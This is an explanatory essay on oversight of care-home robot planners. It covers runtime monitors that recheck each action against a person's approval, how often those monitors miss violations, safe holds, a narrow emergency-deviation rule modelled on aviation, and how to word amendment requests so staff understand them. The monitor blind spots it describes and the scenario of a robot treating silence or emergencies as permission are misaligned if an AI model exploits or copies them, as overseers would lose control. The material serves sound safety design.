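The two checks run fast enough that there is no need to skip them to save time. In simulation, they took less than one microsecond together. On a real robot, sending a message between programs typically adds 100 to 500 microseconds, which is still less than the 1,000 to 10,000 microseconds an arm's control loop takes.

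### A check just before each effect

A plan that passes every test can be wrong a minute later, so the monitor has to check again just before each physical action, such as closing the hand, lifting the jug or turning on the tap.

Version numbers make this practical. The software gives the plan a new number whenever the planner alters it. It gives the scene a new number whenever there is a change in a fact the approval record relies on, such as what is in the jug or who is in the room. When the monitor permits an action, it stores both numbers with the permission. If either number has changed by the time the robot is about to act, the permission lapses and the monitor checks again. The lapse doesn't void the person's approval. The detour round the chair, for example, would produce a new plan number and then pass the fresh check.

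Suppose the monitor permits the robot to grasp the plastic jug under plan 1 and scene 8. While the arm is reaching, a colleague pours hot water into the jug, and scene 8 becomes scene 9. The monitor stops the hand from closing, finds that the jug is no longer empty, and suspends the approval.

This works only if a camera sees the water. If nothing has looked into the jug for a minute, the scene number stays at 8 although the scene has changed. Evidence therefore needs an age limit, which depends on how quickly the fact could change. Suppose the robot last measured a resident at distance *d*, must stay at least *c* away, and could be wrong by *e*. If the resident can approach at speed *v* and the robot is moving towards them at speed *u*, the measurement is good for at most

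$$t_{\max}=\frac{d-c-e}{v+u}$$

With *d* = 1.6 m, *c* = 1.0 m, *e* = 0.1 m, *v* = 1.0 m/s and *u* = 0.5 m/s, that is a third of a second, in which the robot has to react and stop. A sighting of the cloth on its hook might stay valid for several minutes.

Li, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *ADF-EA*, describe a Huawei system that similarly ties permission to evidence. Each device action has a contract with the conditions for starting it, its intended effect, the evidence that would confirm the effect, and the rules for an interruption. The software records the contract's exact version when it begins an action. In one simulated example, the software ignores a heater's own report of success and counts the target as reached only after three consecutive readings from a separate sensor, taken a second apart and none more than 20 seconds old. Evidence stays in the log after it expires or newer evidence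 contradicts it, but it can no longer support another action.

ADF-EA also separates accepting a revised plan from permitting its steps, so each step still needs its own check when its turn comes. In the kitchen, a staff member might agree that the robot can move the walking frame and then rinse the jug, but the jug may no longer be empty when the robot gets to it.

Sometimes the robot can't tell whether its last action worked. Li and colleagues use the example of putting an object in a cabinet. If the robot has confirmed that the cabinet is open and the door later swings shut, it may open the door again. But if it has put the object inside and can't confirm this, it may only look again or stop.

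They prove that no software can do better without more information. Suppose a care-home robot can't tell whether it has dropped a tablet into a resident's cup or the tablet has stuck in the dispenser. To be sure of finishing the job if the tablet is stuck, the robot must eventually dispense again. But it has the same information if the tablet is in the cup, so it would dispense again then too and give a double dose. It therefore can't guarantee a finished job while also ruling out false claims of success and double doses. The safe choice is to stop and get a person to look.

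In simulation, ADF-EA completed all 14 test conditions designed to allow completion and sent no forbidden commands. In a separate household test, agents using it made all three needed repairs and did not wrongly repeat an action when evidence was missing. Both tests were small and assume that the contracts are correct and that the software interprets its observations correctly. A robot that mistakes a full jug for an empty one would satisfy the contract and still spill the water.

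### What the monitor caught in 1,000 simulated trials

Qin and colleagues tested their program on a simulated arm with a mobile base, running 1,000 trials for each method. In half the trials, the planner requested an action it was not authorized to take. In the others, an allowed action went wrong after it started, for instance because the arm pushed too hard or a person came too close.

| | No checks | Two systems that check only before an action | Full program |
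|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized actions intercepted | 0% | 96.2% | 96.2% |
| Violations detected during an action | 0% | 0% | 61.3% |
| Unsafe continuation after a violation | 100% | 100% | 22.2% |

In the pooled counts, the checks before an action stopped all but 17 of 507 unauthorized requests, and watching the robot afterwards did not improve that result. The program refused none of the 493 legitimate requests, but the two kinds were easy to tell apart in the simulation, and they wouldn't be in a real care home.

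The 61.3% detection rate is weaker evidence about real robots because it mostly reflects a setting the researchers chose. The simulation detected each violation with a preset probability, from 0.3 to 0.9 depending on the surroundings and 0.6 on average, rather than modeling a camera that might miss something. When the researchers set this sensitivity to 1.0 everywhere, detection rose to 96.4% and unsafe continuation fell to zero. A real monitor that sensitive would probably raise more false alarms.

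The fall in unsafe continuation from 100% to 22.2% also overstates the improvement. With the sensitivity at zero, the program detected nothing, yet its unsafe continuation was 79.6%. About a fifth of the violations were therefore neither detected nor counted as unsafe. Most of these were probably people coming too close in surroundings where the program ignores them, because such uncounted violations nearly disappear once the sensitivity is high enough for the program to watch for people.

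The program detected 69% to 76% of violations involving force, speed, retries or a failed result, but only 50.3% of entries into forbidden zones and 24.8% of cases where a person came too close. The last figure is low because the program checks for people only in spaces marked as shared with them. A care home would mark every space as shared, so detection should be better there, but a robot with the wrong setting would miss the violations that matter most in a care home.

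A rule that voids an approval when the robot breaks a limit takes effect only if something detects the break. At 61.3%, the robot would carry on under an approval that should have ended after nearly four violations in ten. If a job had three independent violations, the monitor would catch all three only 0.613³ = 23% of the time. Looking repeatedly helps when a violation lasts. With a detection probability *s* per look, the chance of catching it within *k* looks is

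$$1-(1-s)^k$$

For *s* = 0.6, this is 84% after two looks and 94% after three. But the formula assumes that the looks are independent, and a camera whose view is blocked by a pillar will miss the same person every time.

It is better to test as much as possible before the robot acts, while it can still refuse, and to assume that the monitor will miss some of what happens later. A speed cap built into the motors works even if nothing detects the person. An expiry time also limits how long an undetected failure can last.

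### When the motion changes but the subgoal does not

Qin and colleagues acknowledge that their checks suit robots whose planners call separate skills. A single learned policy that does the whole job may have no separate calls to check. The kitchen robot's subgoal could remain "carry the jug to the sink" while the policy grips the jug by its rim instead of its handle, tilts it further or swings the arm wider. Different light on the jug may be enough to cause this, without any change to the software or the plan's version number.

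For such policies, Qin and colleagues suggest limiting the movement itself, such as the speed of the hand or the space it may enter. A monitor can enforce these limits without understanding how the policy works. But it can't detect a change that stays within them, and a movement may be nearly over before its target is clear. If the plastic jug and the tea stand side by side, the hand takes much the same path to either for most of the way, so the check on the object has to come just before the hand closes.

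An approver who cares about the grip or the tilt needs a limit that a sensor can measure, such as "keep the jug within 10 degrees of upright".

A monitor that uses the planner's cameras and recognition software will make the same mistakes as the planner. The separate sensor in ADF-EA's heater example avoids this problem, and a force sensor in the robot's wrist could do the same for the jug.

### What a safe hold looks like

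A humanoid robot falls over if its power is cut, possibly onto a resident, and some grippers let go. So during a hold, the robot should stop the job but keep its balance and grip and leave its sensors on. It still needs an emergency stop button in case the controller is at fault.

Getting into a hold can take a few movements, and the approver should agree to these along with the plan. For the kitchen robot, they might be:

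| When the monitor blocks the next action | Hold |
|---|---|
| The hand has not touched the jug | Draw the arm back and stand still |
| The robot is carrying the empty jug | Stop and keep hold of it, or put it down if the table or sink is within reach |
| The robot is rinsing the jug | Turn off the tap and leave the jug in the sink |
| The robot is in a doorway | Go back along the approved route to the nearest clear spot |
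| The robot has already lifted the glass jug of tea | Lower it to where it came from if that spot is clear, and otherwise keep it level and call staff |

Holding the robot should not depend on undoing what it has done. In Qin and colleagues' simulation, attempts to return to an earlier safe state succeeded only 53.3% of the time. Some actions had nothing to reverse, and attempts to reverse the others still failed about one time in ten.

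Some jobs can't be stopped safely halfway through. If a robot is lifting a resident out of bed, freezing mid-lift may be worse than finishing. Holding the robot might then mean having it lower the resident onto the nearest support, and a staff member should be there throughout the job.

### Which steps may continue

Under the kitchen record, a suspended approval stops the whole job. A less disruptive record could suspend only the steps the problem affects. ROBUST-TAMP already does this in planning, holding back only actions that involve objects or places a correction may need. ADF-EA's rules also let unrelated actions go ahead, but its tests didn't cover this because they ran actions one at a time.

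The robot should continue a step only if the step uses none of the objects, places or tools in dispute, relies on none of the assumptions in doubt, and leaves the approver free to answer either way. If a walking frame blocks the sink, the robot can finish wiping the table while it waits. If it has just mistaken the tea for the plastic jug, it should not touch anything else. If the sensors that detect people fail, it should move only as needed to stay upright.

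### How long to wait

An aircraft can't stop in the air, so a pilot who has to wait flies a loop called a holding pattern. FAA's *ATC Clearances and Aircraft Separation* (2015) explains what controllers must do when they clear a flight only partway to its destination and expect a delay. They must tell the pilot when to expect further clearance, estimate any additional delay, and give holding instructions unless the pattern is on the chart.

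If no holding instructions have arrived and the chart shows no holding pattern, the pilot should ask for instructions before reaching the point where the clearance ends. A pilot who can't get through flies a standard holding pattern there and asks again as soon as possible, while air traffic control protects the aircraft's altitude at that point. Both sides therefore know in advance that, without new instructions, the aircraft will go no further than its clearance allows.

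Robots could also make their requests early. A robot that notices the blocked sink while it is still wiping the table should ask then, rather than wait until it reaches the sink with a jug in its hand.

The expected time should mean something different for a robot. If an aircraft's radio fails, the pilot generally leaves the hold at the expected further clearance time, because fuel is running out and controllers can plan for the aircraft to leave then. A kitchen robot standing on a stable base can wait much longer. If the expected time passes without an answer, the robot should remind someone or end the job, but never treat the silence as permission.

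Suppose the robot asks about the frame at 14:25. It could repeat the question at 14:27 and call a second member of staff at 14:30. If nobody has answered by 14:45, the approval expires. The care home should have a standing rule for what the robot may do then, such as putting down what it is holding and parking out of the way. Otherwise the robot could be stuck in the middle of the dining room without permission to move.

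The monitor may also crash. Qin and colleagues' program then halts all actions by default, though they concede that halting can itself cause failures when time is short. Halting is the right default for clearing a table, provided that the controller can hold the robot without the monitor.

### Acting first and reporting afterwards

Section 91.123 of the US aviation regulations, published as eCFR's *Compliance with ATC clearances and instructions* (1989), allows pilots to depart from a clearance without prior agreement only in an emergency or in response to an automatic collision-avoidance alert. In either case, the pilot must notify air traffic control "as soon as possible".

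eCFR's *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command* (section 91.3) allows the pilot to depart from the flight rules in an in-flight emergency that requires immediate action, but only "to the extent required to meet that emergency". The FAA can ask for a written report. Its *Emergency Procedures* (2015) adds that a pilot who uses this authority to depart from a clearance must then obtain an amended one.

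The collision alerts are a separate exception because they also cover situations that are not emergencies. FAA's *Notification to Air Traffic Control (ATC) of Deviations From ATC Clearances* added this exception to the regulations in 1995, following a policy that dated from early trials of the equipment. A pilot who gets an alert doesn't have to decide whether the situation is serious enough to count as an emergency. A separate device has detected the other aircraft and signals the pilot to climb or descend.

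Researchers who run studies on people have a similar exception. An ethics committee, which US rules call an institutional review board, approves the study's protocol in advance. Under section 46.108 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2020), researchers must wait for approval before changing the protocol, "except when necessary to eliminate apparent immediate hazards to the subject". The hazard only has to be apparent, so the exception still covers a researcher if the danger turns out not to have been real. It doesn't cover changes that would only improve the study.

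For trials of new drugs, section 312.30 of the eCFR lets the sponsor make such a change immediately. The sponsor must then send the FDA a protocol amendment and notify the review board.

Universities add deadlines for reporting emergency changes. The University of Wisconsin–Madison IRB expects these changes to be rare, and its *changes to eliminate an apparent immediate hazard to subjects* gives investigators five business days to report one in a study of an experimental device, and 14 in any other study. They report it both as an unexpected problem and as a change to the protocol, which separates what happened from how the study should continue. Under Johns Hopkins Medicine's *103.9 Organization Policy on Review of Changes in Approved Research* (2025), the board must then decide whether the modified study still protects participants' welfare, so an emergency change doesn't automatically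 become the new protocol.

### How flight crews misuse the exception

*Flightcrew Human Factors in Message Complexity and Clearance Negotiation* (Cardosi and Lennertz, 2022), a study from the US government's Volpe transportation research center, examined more than 4,000 official reports of incidents over oceans and during the cruising part of flights. It describes a dozen incidents in which crews left their assigned route or altitude because of weather or turbulence, or deviated farther than they had permission to.

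In one incident, a crew asked to go 40 nautical miles to the right of their route. The controller refused because of other traffic. Two minutes later, the crew reported that they were going 40 miles to the left instead, without saying that they were using the captain's emergency authority. The controller had to warn them about an aircraft behind them. Another crew whose request was refused went ahead without telling anyone.

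A third crew asked to go 30 miles off their route, and the controller saw them 35 miles off it. When the controller asked whether they wanted more than 30, they answered only "Roger". The crew then received a warning about a possible violation, and twenty minutes later the pilot explained that he had used captain's authority to avoid a storm cell.

Avoiding the weather may have been the right decision in all three cases. The crews' mistake was to use the exception without telling the controllers, or to claim it only afterwards. Meanwhile, the controllers were keeping other aircraft clear of routes the crews had already left.

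The incidents don't show how often crews misuse the exception. If a pilot declares an emergency or tells the controller they are acting on their own authority, nobody files a violation, so the reports leave out most cases in which pilots used the exception properly.

The North Atlantic has a set procedure for crews who can't get a clearance in time. If they go 5 nautical miles or more off their route, they climb or descend 300 feet, depending on their heading and the side they turn to. This puts them between the altitudes other aircraft normally use. They must also keep trying to get a clearance and keep controllers informed. But some crews used the procedure when it didn't apply. One climbed 300 feet because it believed every deviation of more than 10 miles required it, and another used the procedure on a route it apparently didn't cover.

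Slow answers seem to be part of the problem. Cardosi and Lennertz also found seven reports from 2011 to 2019 in which pilots asked to go round bad weather, received a refusal or no reply, and went anyway without following the procedure. They conclude that controllers need to answer such requests promptly. A care home that takes ten minutes to answer its robot will come under pressure to let the robot decide more for itself, and calling more situations emergencies would be an easy way to allow that.

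Returning to the route is a separate decision from leaving it. The safety note *Adverse weather deviations* advises pilots to check with the controller before turning back, because an unexpected turn could bring them into conflict with other aircraft. A companion note, *Pilot actions on completion of an adverse weather deviation*, says crews over an ocean may sometimes return without giving notice first.

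### An emergency rule for robots

A pilot's emergency authority comes from the regulations, not from the clearance. A robot's should likewise come from a standing rule that the care home and the maker have agreed, and not from the approval of a particular job. The effect ceiling then still describes everything the approval can permit. The rule could read:

1. An emergency exists only if a person faces an apparent immediate risk of injury, the approver can't answer in time, and the ordinary hold would not remove the risk. A safety program separate from the planner decides this, using triggers that people have set in advance.
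2. The robot takes the smallest action that removes the risk, chosen from a short list that the maker has tested. It might stop, draw back its arm, lower its load or move away.
3. The robot announces what it is doing at once and alerts the approver. Its report covers what it detected, what it did, which limits it exceeded and where everything is now.
4. The robot then holds. It doesn't return to the old plan until a person has looked at the situation and renewed or amended the approval.

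A blocked sink or a job that will run past 14:45 is not an emergency under this rule. A refusal from the approver doesn't create an emergency either, even if the planner now labels the walking frame a tripping hazard.

Suppose the robot is carrying the jug to the sink when a resident stumbles towards it. If the robot stood still, the resident could fall against its outstretched arm. The safety program checks that the space behind is clear, draws in the arm and backs the robot 0.7 m away from its route, which is 0.2 m beyond the tolerance. The robot then stops, still holding the jug, and calls for staff.

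The robot could drive back to its route in a few seconds, but the resident may now be on the floor nearby, and staff may be kneeling there to help. The planner's record of where people are is least reliable just after an emergency, so a person should check the room before the robot moves again.

This differs from an ordinary pause. In Qin and colleagues' example, a robot pauses when someone walks into its workspace and resumes once they have gone. The kitchen record allows such a pause for up to two minutes. The robot stays within its limits throughout, so the approval can continue as long as the assumptions behind it hold.

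The robot only backs away and doesn't try to catch the resident, because a robot that nobody has tested for catching people could injure them badly. If it did try, a false alarm would make it grab at someone who was just walking past. If a maker develops and tests a safe way to steady a falling person, the care home can add it to the list.

The care home should also review how often the robot uses the rule. Three emergencies in a week on the same stretch of floor would suggest that the approved route passes too close to where people walk, and staff should move the route.

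## Asking for the new approval so that the answer means something

When the kitchen robot finds the sink blocked and calls for help, a staff member has to read its request and answer. The answer protects residents only if they understand the change. Airline pilots often agree to changes they have not understood, even though they train for this kind of decision and their own lives depend on it.

### Pilots who let the automation go ahead

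Under management by consent, a machine proposes an action and carries it out only if the operator agrees. A robot that asks before changing its plan works the same way. *Management by consent in human-machine systems* (Olson and Sarter, 2001) reports a test of how well this protects a flight. Thirty Boeing 757 pilots flew eight simulated descents while responding to air traffic clearances, and each descent contained a different conflict. In some, the clearance itself was wrong, and in others the automation carried out the clearance incorrectly.

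The pilots often missed the conflict and so did not stop the automation, especially when they were short of time. They were worse at detecting faults in how the automation carried out a clearance than faults in the clearance itself, and they did worst when the automation did more than they expected.

*Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2001) describes automation that does too much. When a pilot entered a new landing runway in the 757's flight computer, the software also deleted every altitude limit for the descent. A new runway often means landing in the opposite direction, so the old limits may no longer apply. But if the controller has only moved the aircraft to a parallel runway, the limits still apply. Pilots often missed the deletion because they were checking for the change they had asked for.

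Olson and Sarter (1999), in *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems*, sort such conflicts into types, most of which have a close equivalent in the kitchen:

| Conflict | In the cockpit | In the kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Inappropriate goal | The clearance clashes with another rule or limit on the flight | Move a frame that a resident needs |
| Impossible goal | Descend to an altitude above the aircraft | Rinse the jug while the water is off |
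| Automation does less than expected | The automation leaves out part of the clearance | The robot moves the frame, but not far enough to clear the sink |
| Automation does more than expected | The software deletes altitude limits after a runway change | The robot moves the frame and the chair beside it |

The information a pilot needed was often available but hard to pick out. Olson reports that among the pilots who opened the page they needed to detect one error, nearly a quarter still missed it. The page was full of numbers that looked alike.

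Telling people to be suspicious of the machine may not help. Olson (1999) found in his doctoral thesis, *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, that poor detection was associated with both high trust in air traffic control and low trust in the automation. He attributes the misses to the pilots' inability to predict what the automation would do and to its poor feedback on its goals and actions. A robot's request can improve the feedback directly, and it can help with prediction by describing the effects of the change before the robot acts.

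### How often people miss a faulty clearance

Hooey, Wickens and colleagues (2009), in *Predicting the Unpredictable*, pooled results from 26 studies of how pilots respond to unexpected events, including Olson and Sarter's. Four of the studies put errors into clearances and compared ways of delivering them. The pilots missed this share of the errors:

| Error in the clearance | Text only | Text and voice |
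|---|---|---|
| All errors | 69% | 38% |
| Inappropriate but possible | 85% | 50% |
| Impossible | 54% | 44% |

The difference for impossible clearances was not statistically significant. Pilots who received clearances by voice alone missed 33%, but that figure comes from only 18 people in one study.

The middle row matters most for robots. A planner will usually discard a step that the robot can't carry out, so the bad requests that reach a person will tend to be possible but unwise, like moving the walking frame. The exact percentages won't carry over to a care home, because they come from simulations, and many of the 26 studies tested one private pilot flying alone rather than the two professionals an airline would have. Still, the gap between text and voice is large enough to suggest that a robot should speak the main point of its request as well as display it.

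Pilots who also saw the cleared route drawn on a display missed 64% of errors, almost the same as the 65% missed without the drawing. The drawing seemed to help a little with inappropriate clearances, where pilots missed 75% instead of 86%, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. So although SHRIMP's users reported a stronger sense of control, this doesn't show that they would notice a bad step in the simulation.

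### Revised clearances that looked like the old ones

Controllers can send clearances to the cockpit as text, and pilots can load parts of them directly into the flight computer. Cardosi and Lennertz examined 85 reports that pilots submitted about errors involving these messages, in addition to the 4,000 official incident reports. The pilots' reports can't show how common the errors are, but they include the pilots' own explanations.

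In one report from 2016, a crew received a revised clearance before take-off. The first page read "cleared as filed", which normally means that the route in the flight plan stands. The next page contained an amendment assigning the crew the STAAV 6 departure procedure. The captain and first officer both missed it and flew a different procedure, TRALR 6. The clearance was complete and correct, but its first words gave the crew a reason to stop reading closely.

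Another crew was about to cross the Atlantic with a clearance that differed from the flight plan by one digit at each of two points. The plan had them crossing 30° and 20° west at 50° north, but the clearance moved both crossings to 51° north, about 60 nautical miles away. Although they had just reread their airline's instructions on Atlantic clearances, they left the old points in the computer. They found the mistake after an exchange with a radio operator, before they reached either point. The pilot wrote that they had apparently seen what they expected to see.

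Deletions are also easy to miss. A flight crew compared a printed revision with the route in the computer and didn't notice that the controller had removed two points to keep the aircraft away from other traffic. When they accepted the route, the aircraft turned straight towards the next remaining point. The crew assumed this was a fault, steered back to the old course and put the missing points back in.

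Some crews noticed one change in a message and missed another. One pilot asked for a higher altitude and received a refusal in large letters, followed by a clearance to a different altitude in small letters. The crew read the refusal and stayed at their current altitude. Another crew read a new route around bad weather but missed that the same message cancelled an altitude clearance.

### How controllers amend a route

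US controllers have a rule for making changes easier to follow. FAA's *Section 2. Clearances*, part of its order for controllers, lists four ways to amend a route:

- name the part that is changing, then give the change
- give the change, then state that the rest of the route is unchanged
- clear the aircraft direct to a point on its existing route
- read out the entire route with the change included

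When an air traffic controller amends a route or an altitude, they must repeat every altitude restriction that still applies, because the latest clearance takes precedence over earlier ones. Under the FAA's manual for pilots, if a controller changes the altitude an aircraft must maintain and leaves out earlier altitude restrictions, the omission cancels them. Suppose a crew is cleared to climb to 29,000 feet and must cross certain points on the way at set heights. If the controller changes the final altitude to 25,000 feet without mentioning those heights, the crew no longer has to meet them.

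Cardosi and Lennertz describe one report in which a pilot did not understand that an amended clearance had cancelled the two climb clearances before it.

A robot should adopt only part of this. If two answers about the same step conflict, the later one should count. But an omission should never remove a limit. If a staff member permits the robot to move a frame and doesn't mention the 1.0 m distance from residents, they have not agreed to let it go closer. Pilots and controllers can use omission as a signal because they have learned the same rule, but a care worker answering on a phone has not. The amendment should change only the entries it names.

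Some flight computers drop the departure procedure when a crew loads a revised route, even if the procedure is the same in both clearances, and the pilots have to enter it again. Several crews in Cardosi and Lennertz's study forgot to do this or didn't know they had to. A robot's monitor should therefore compare the record before and after an amendment, and stop the robot from continuing if anything has changed that the approver did not agree to.

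### The difference or the whole plan

A robot could show the approver only what has changed, or it could show the whole new plan. Aviation has had trouble with both.

A partial reroute sent as a text clearance gives a new path to a point further along the route and leaves the rest unchanged. It reads roughly "cleared to" a point "via" a new route, but some cockpit displays may not show the new route until the pilot loads the message. According to AIN's *Pilot Errors Prompt FAA Alert on CPDLC Procedures* (2023), some pilots have read the clearance as permission to fly straight to the point. Twenty deviations at Teterboro Airport in New Jersey in 2022 drew attention to the problem, and the FAA issued a safety alert.

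As a remedy, US en route controllers have added a second text with the complete route. Cardosi and Lennertz report that specialists have the impression this reduces errors, but nobody has data to confirm it.

A reader given a complete route has to find the change, and may skim a plan that looks familiar. The crew with the two wrong digits had this problem. Adding the old plan for comparison can make things worse, because the reader may follow the wrong one. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), a group of US government and industry bodies, specifies a format for departure clearances that avoids that mistake. Under CAST's *Equipment and Procedures to Improve Route Entry for RNAV Departures* (2019), the message leaves out the detailed filed route if the cleared route is different.

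| What the approver sees | Likely errors |
|---|---|
| Only the difference | Taking the part for the whole, or missing its effect on a step that stays the same |
| Only the new plan | Missing a small change or a deleted step |
| The old and new plans together | Reading or approving the wrong one |

The second error in the first row is the more worrying one for a robot. Suppose the request reads "move the frame 0.8 m to the left", and the robot's unchanged route from the sink to the rack runs along the left-hand wall. The request looks harmless by itself, but the move will put the frame in the robot's way, and the robot will soon have to ask again.

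The request should therefore start with what changed, including any step the robot would drop, and then show the resulting plan with the new steps marked. The old plan can stay in the log. The new kitchen plan is only six lines long, so the screen can show all of it. For a job with forty steps, the screen could show the affected steps with a few on either side and let the approver open the rest.

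The monitor should work out the difference, again starting from the plan the approver last agreed to.

### What a request should contain

A request for an amendment needs six pieces of information. The monitor can fill in most of them from the approval record and its own forecast.

| Item | What to write | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| What would change | The steps the robot would add, drop, move or alter, in ordinary words | The approver looks for the change and misses it |
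| New effects | What would happen to people, belongings and surfaces that the approved plan would not have affected, and any limit the change would break | The approver agrees to a step and gets a side effect |
| Why | The fact that made the old plan fail | The approver can't suggest a better way round the problem |
| What stays the same | The remaining steps, and every safety limit still in force | The approver assumes too much or too little |
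| Choices | At least one way to leave things alone, and a way to stop | The approver says yes because the job has to get done |
| Time to decide | When the answer is needed, and what the robot will do without one | The approver hurries for no reason |

The planner has to supply the reason for the change, since it has the information about which step failed, but the monitor should check the fact behind that reason where it can. The request can say "A frame is blocking the sink," which a camera can confirm, but it shouldn't include an argument such as "Moving the frame is the safest option."

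Stating the reason is still worthwhile. Olson points out that automated systems often give plenty of feedback about what they are doing but little about why. A pilot who doesn't know the reason may be unable to resolve a conflict with the machine. The crew who steered back to their old course might have stayed on the new one if the message had mentioned traffic.

Each request should cover one decision. Cardosi and Lennertz cite a simulation by Morrow and Rodvold (1993) in which pilots made more mistakes with one message of four commands than with two messages of two commands each. But splitting a message helps only if the parts don't arrive too close together. Pilots did worse when the second message came within five seconds of the first. One crew received a text every five to ten seconds for over a minute, and the pilot monitoring the flight couldn't keep up with the one answering.

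Changes that depend on each other belong in the same request. If the robot can move the frame only by going outside its corridor, a staff member who approves the move and then refuses the route has wasted two decisions. The robot should ask separately about a change that doesn't depend on the others, such as using a different cloth.

The person should have as much time to decide as the situation actually allows. Olson cites research showing that people under time pressure use less of the information in front of them and settle on one approach early. The safe hold removes most of that pressure, but a countdown in the request would bring it back.

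### Two requests about a walking frame

At 14:25 the kitchen robot is wiping the table and notices that a walking frame blocks the sink. A badly designed request might read:

> Path to sink obstructed. Plan updated: clear access to sink, then continue. 20 seconds remaining. APPROVE / CANCEL JOB

Nothing in the request is false, but the staff member can't tell from it that the obstruction is a walking frame, who uses the frame or where it would go. "Clear access to sink" is the planner's name for the step, and it describes the benefit to the robot. The countdown suggests an emergency, although the jug could be left all afternoon. The only alternative to approval is to abandon a half-wiped table, so a busy person will probably approve.

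Here is a better request, with invented details. It comes with a photograph showing the frame outlined and an arrow pointing to its new position.

| Item | Request |
|---|---|
| What would change | One new step before carrying the jug: lift the walking frame in front of the sink and set it down against the wall, 0.8 m away. No steps dropped |
| New effects | The robot would handle a resident's frame. The name on it is Mrs Hall. She is sitting 1.8 m from it now, and it would be 2.6 m from her afterwards. It weighs about 2.5 kg, and the robot's limit is 0.4 kg |
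| Why | The robot can't reach the sink without touching the frame |
| What stays the same | Finish the table, then carry the empty jug to the sink, rinse it and put it in the rack. Stay at least 1.0 m from every resident. Carry no liquid away from the sink. End by 14:45 |
| Choices | 1. I'll move the frame and tell the robot when to go on. 2. Leave the frame, finish the table and end the job. 3. The robot may move this frame once |
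| Time to decide | No hurry. The robot will finish the table and then wait. It will call a second member of staff at 14:30. It won't move the frame without an answer |

The request gives the staff member enough information to apply knowledge the robot lacks. If Mrs Hall usually gets up for her tea at half past two, the extra 0.8 m matters, and the first choice is the obvious answer.

It also includes the weight limit, which is easy to overlook. That limit is part of the effect ceiling, so agreeing to the move adds a step and makes an exception to the ceiling. The exception should cover only this lift and end when the frame is back on the floor.

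The two choices that leave the frame to people are listed first, and no choice is preselected. The second choice lets the staff member refuse without losing the part of the job that has gone well.

This version is much longer than the bad one and may not fit on one phone screen. If it doesn't, the change, the new effects and the photograph should come first. A person could miss a new effect placed further down, just as the crew read "cleared as filed" and missed the next page. The robot could also ask aloud, "May I move Mrs Hall's walking frame?" That short question includes the two facts most likely to make someone stop and think, whose frame it is and that the robot plans to move it.

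### Recording the answer

Even when a robot asks for approval clearly, it can record the wrong answer. Robots that take instructions in ordinary language are particularly at risk of this, because people ask questions and think aloud before they decide, and a robot may mistake those remarks for a decision.

Pilots have mistaken questions for clearances. In one incident that Cardosi and Lennertz describe, a controller asked a crew when they could accept an altitude of 37,000 feet. A minute later the aircraft was climbing, although the controller had only asked what was possible. A staff member might similarly ask the robot, "Could you get past if the frame were by the wall?" The software should count only a definite choice as permission, not a question like this. If the reply is unclear, the robot should ask which choice the person means.

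A refusal needs to be just as plain. Under international guidance, controllers should now answer "unable" when they can't grant the altitude a crew has requested, before or along with any offer of a different one. When controllers sent only the alternative, crews too often flew to the altitude they had asked for. If a staff member replies "just leave the jug on the table", the record should contain both a refusal to let the robot move the frame and the new instruction. If it contains only the instruction, the planner might later have the robot move the frame for some other reason.

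Pilots read back the altitudes, headings and runways in a clearance so that the controller can correct a mistake. After the staff member answers, the robot should read back the approval in the same way, such as "I may move Mrs Hall's frame to the wall once. Everything else stays the same." The readback should come from the entry that the monitor has stored, because if the planner repeated what it had heard, the staff member could hear a correct readback even though the stored entry was wrong.

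A correct readback confirms the instruction but not what the automation will do with it. One crew correctly read back an instruction to descend along a published arrival route, which required them to stay above 24,000 feet until a certain point, but their flight computer took them below that height too early. So even after a correct readback, the monitor still has to check each movement of the frame.

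The system should also check that the person has read the request, since it is easy to tap a button without reading. Olson found that when a system loaded clearances automatically, pilots knew less about the state of their aircraft and were less likely to notice an instruction to "descend" to an altitude above them. Manual entry causes its own errors, so a small task might be a reasonable compromise. For example, the staff member could be required to tap the frame in the photograph to choose the third option. This takes a second and shows that they have at least looked at the right object.

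Some requests may deserve a second reader, who should see the request before hearing anyone else's account of it. In one report, a first officer read the instruction "except turn left" aloud as "expect", and the captain then looked at the text and confirmed the wrong version. Under international guidance, each pilot should read a message silently before they discuss it. When Lennertz and Cardosi reviewed the procedures of seven airlines in 2015, only one required this. Two suggested reading the message aloud, and four had no set procedure.

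Hooey and colleagues, by contrast, suggest that reading text clearances aloud could help crews catch errors. Their figures don't quite support that, because in the studies the controller spoke the clearance directly. A crew member reading from a screen can misread the text and pass on the mistake. So it makes sense for the robot to speak its request to everyone who has to answer, and for each of them to read the text before they confer.

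The same problem arises when somebody passes a request along. FAA controllers must relay clearances word for word, and a care home should apply that rule to colleagues and to any software that shortens messages for a phone. A summary such as "robot wants to move something by the sink" would leave out Mrs Hall.

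## Choosing how often to ask and testing the rule

Even a clear request interrupts a staff member's work, so a care home has to decide which changes are worth asking about. It should do this in advance, when it sets the tolerances, agreed alternatives and evaluation criteria in the approval record.

### A rule for when to ask

Four quantities matter for each kind of change:

- *p*, the chance that the change is one the approver should refuse
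- *r*, the chance that the approver notices this when asked
- *L*, the loss if such a change goes ahead
- *c*, the cost of interrupting the approver

If the robot goes ahead without asking, the expected loss is *pL*. If it asks, it incurs the cost *c*, and a bad change still gets through whenever the approver misses the problem. The expected cost of asking is therefore *c* + *p*(1 − *r*)*L*. Asking is better when this is less than *pL*, which simplifies to

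$$p\,r\,L>c$$

The numbers below are invented. The unit is one interruption, so *c* = 1. An *L* of 400 means staff would accept 400 interruptions to prevent one trip with the tea, knowing that most trips would end without a spill.

| | Detour of 0.3 m round a chair | Scouring pad, with no cloth left | Glass jug of hot tea |
|---|---|---|---|
| *p* | 0.01 | 0.3 | 0.95 |
| *r* | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| *L* | 5 | 10 | 400 |
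| *prL* | 0.04 | 2.4 | 304 |
| Ask? | No | Yes | Yes |

Rough estimates are good enough for the detour and the tea. The detour's product would have to be 25 times larger before asking made sense. The pad is closer to the threshold for asking. If *p* were 0.1 instead of 0.3, its product would be 0.8 and the robot would go ahead, so staff should think more carefully about cases like this one.

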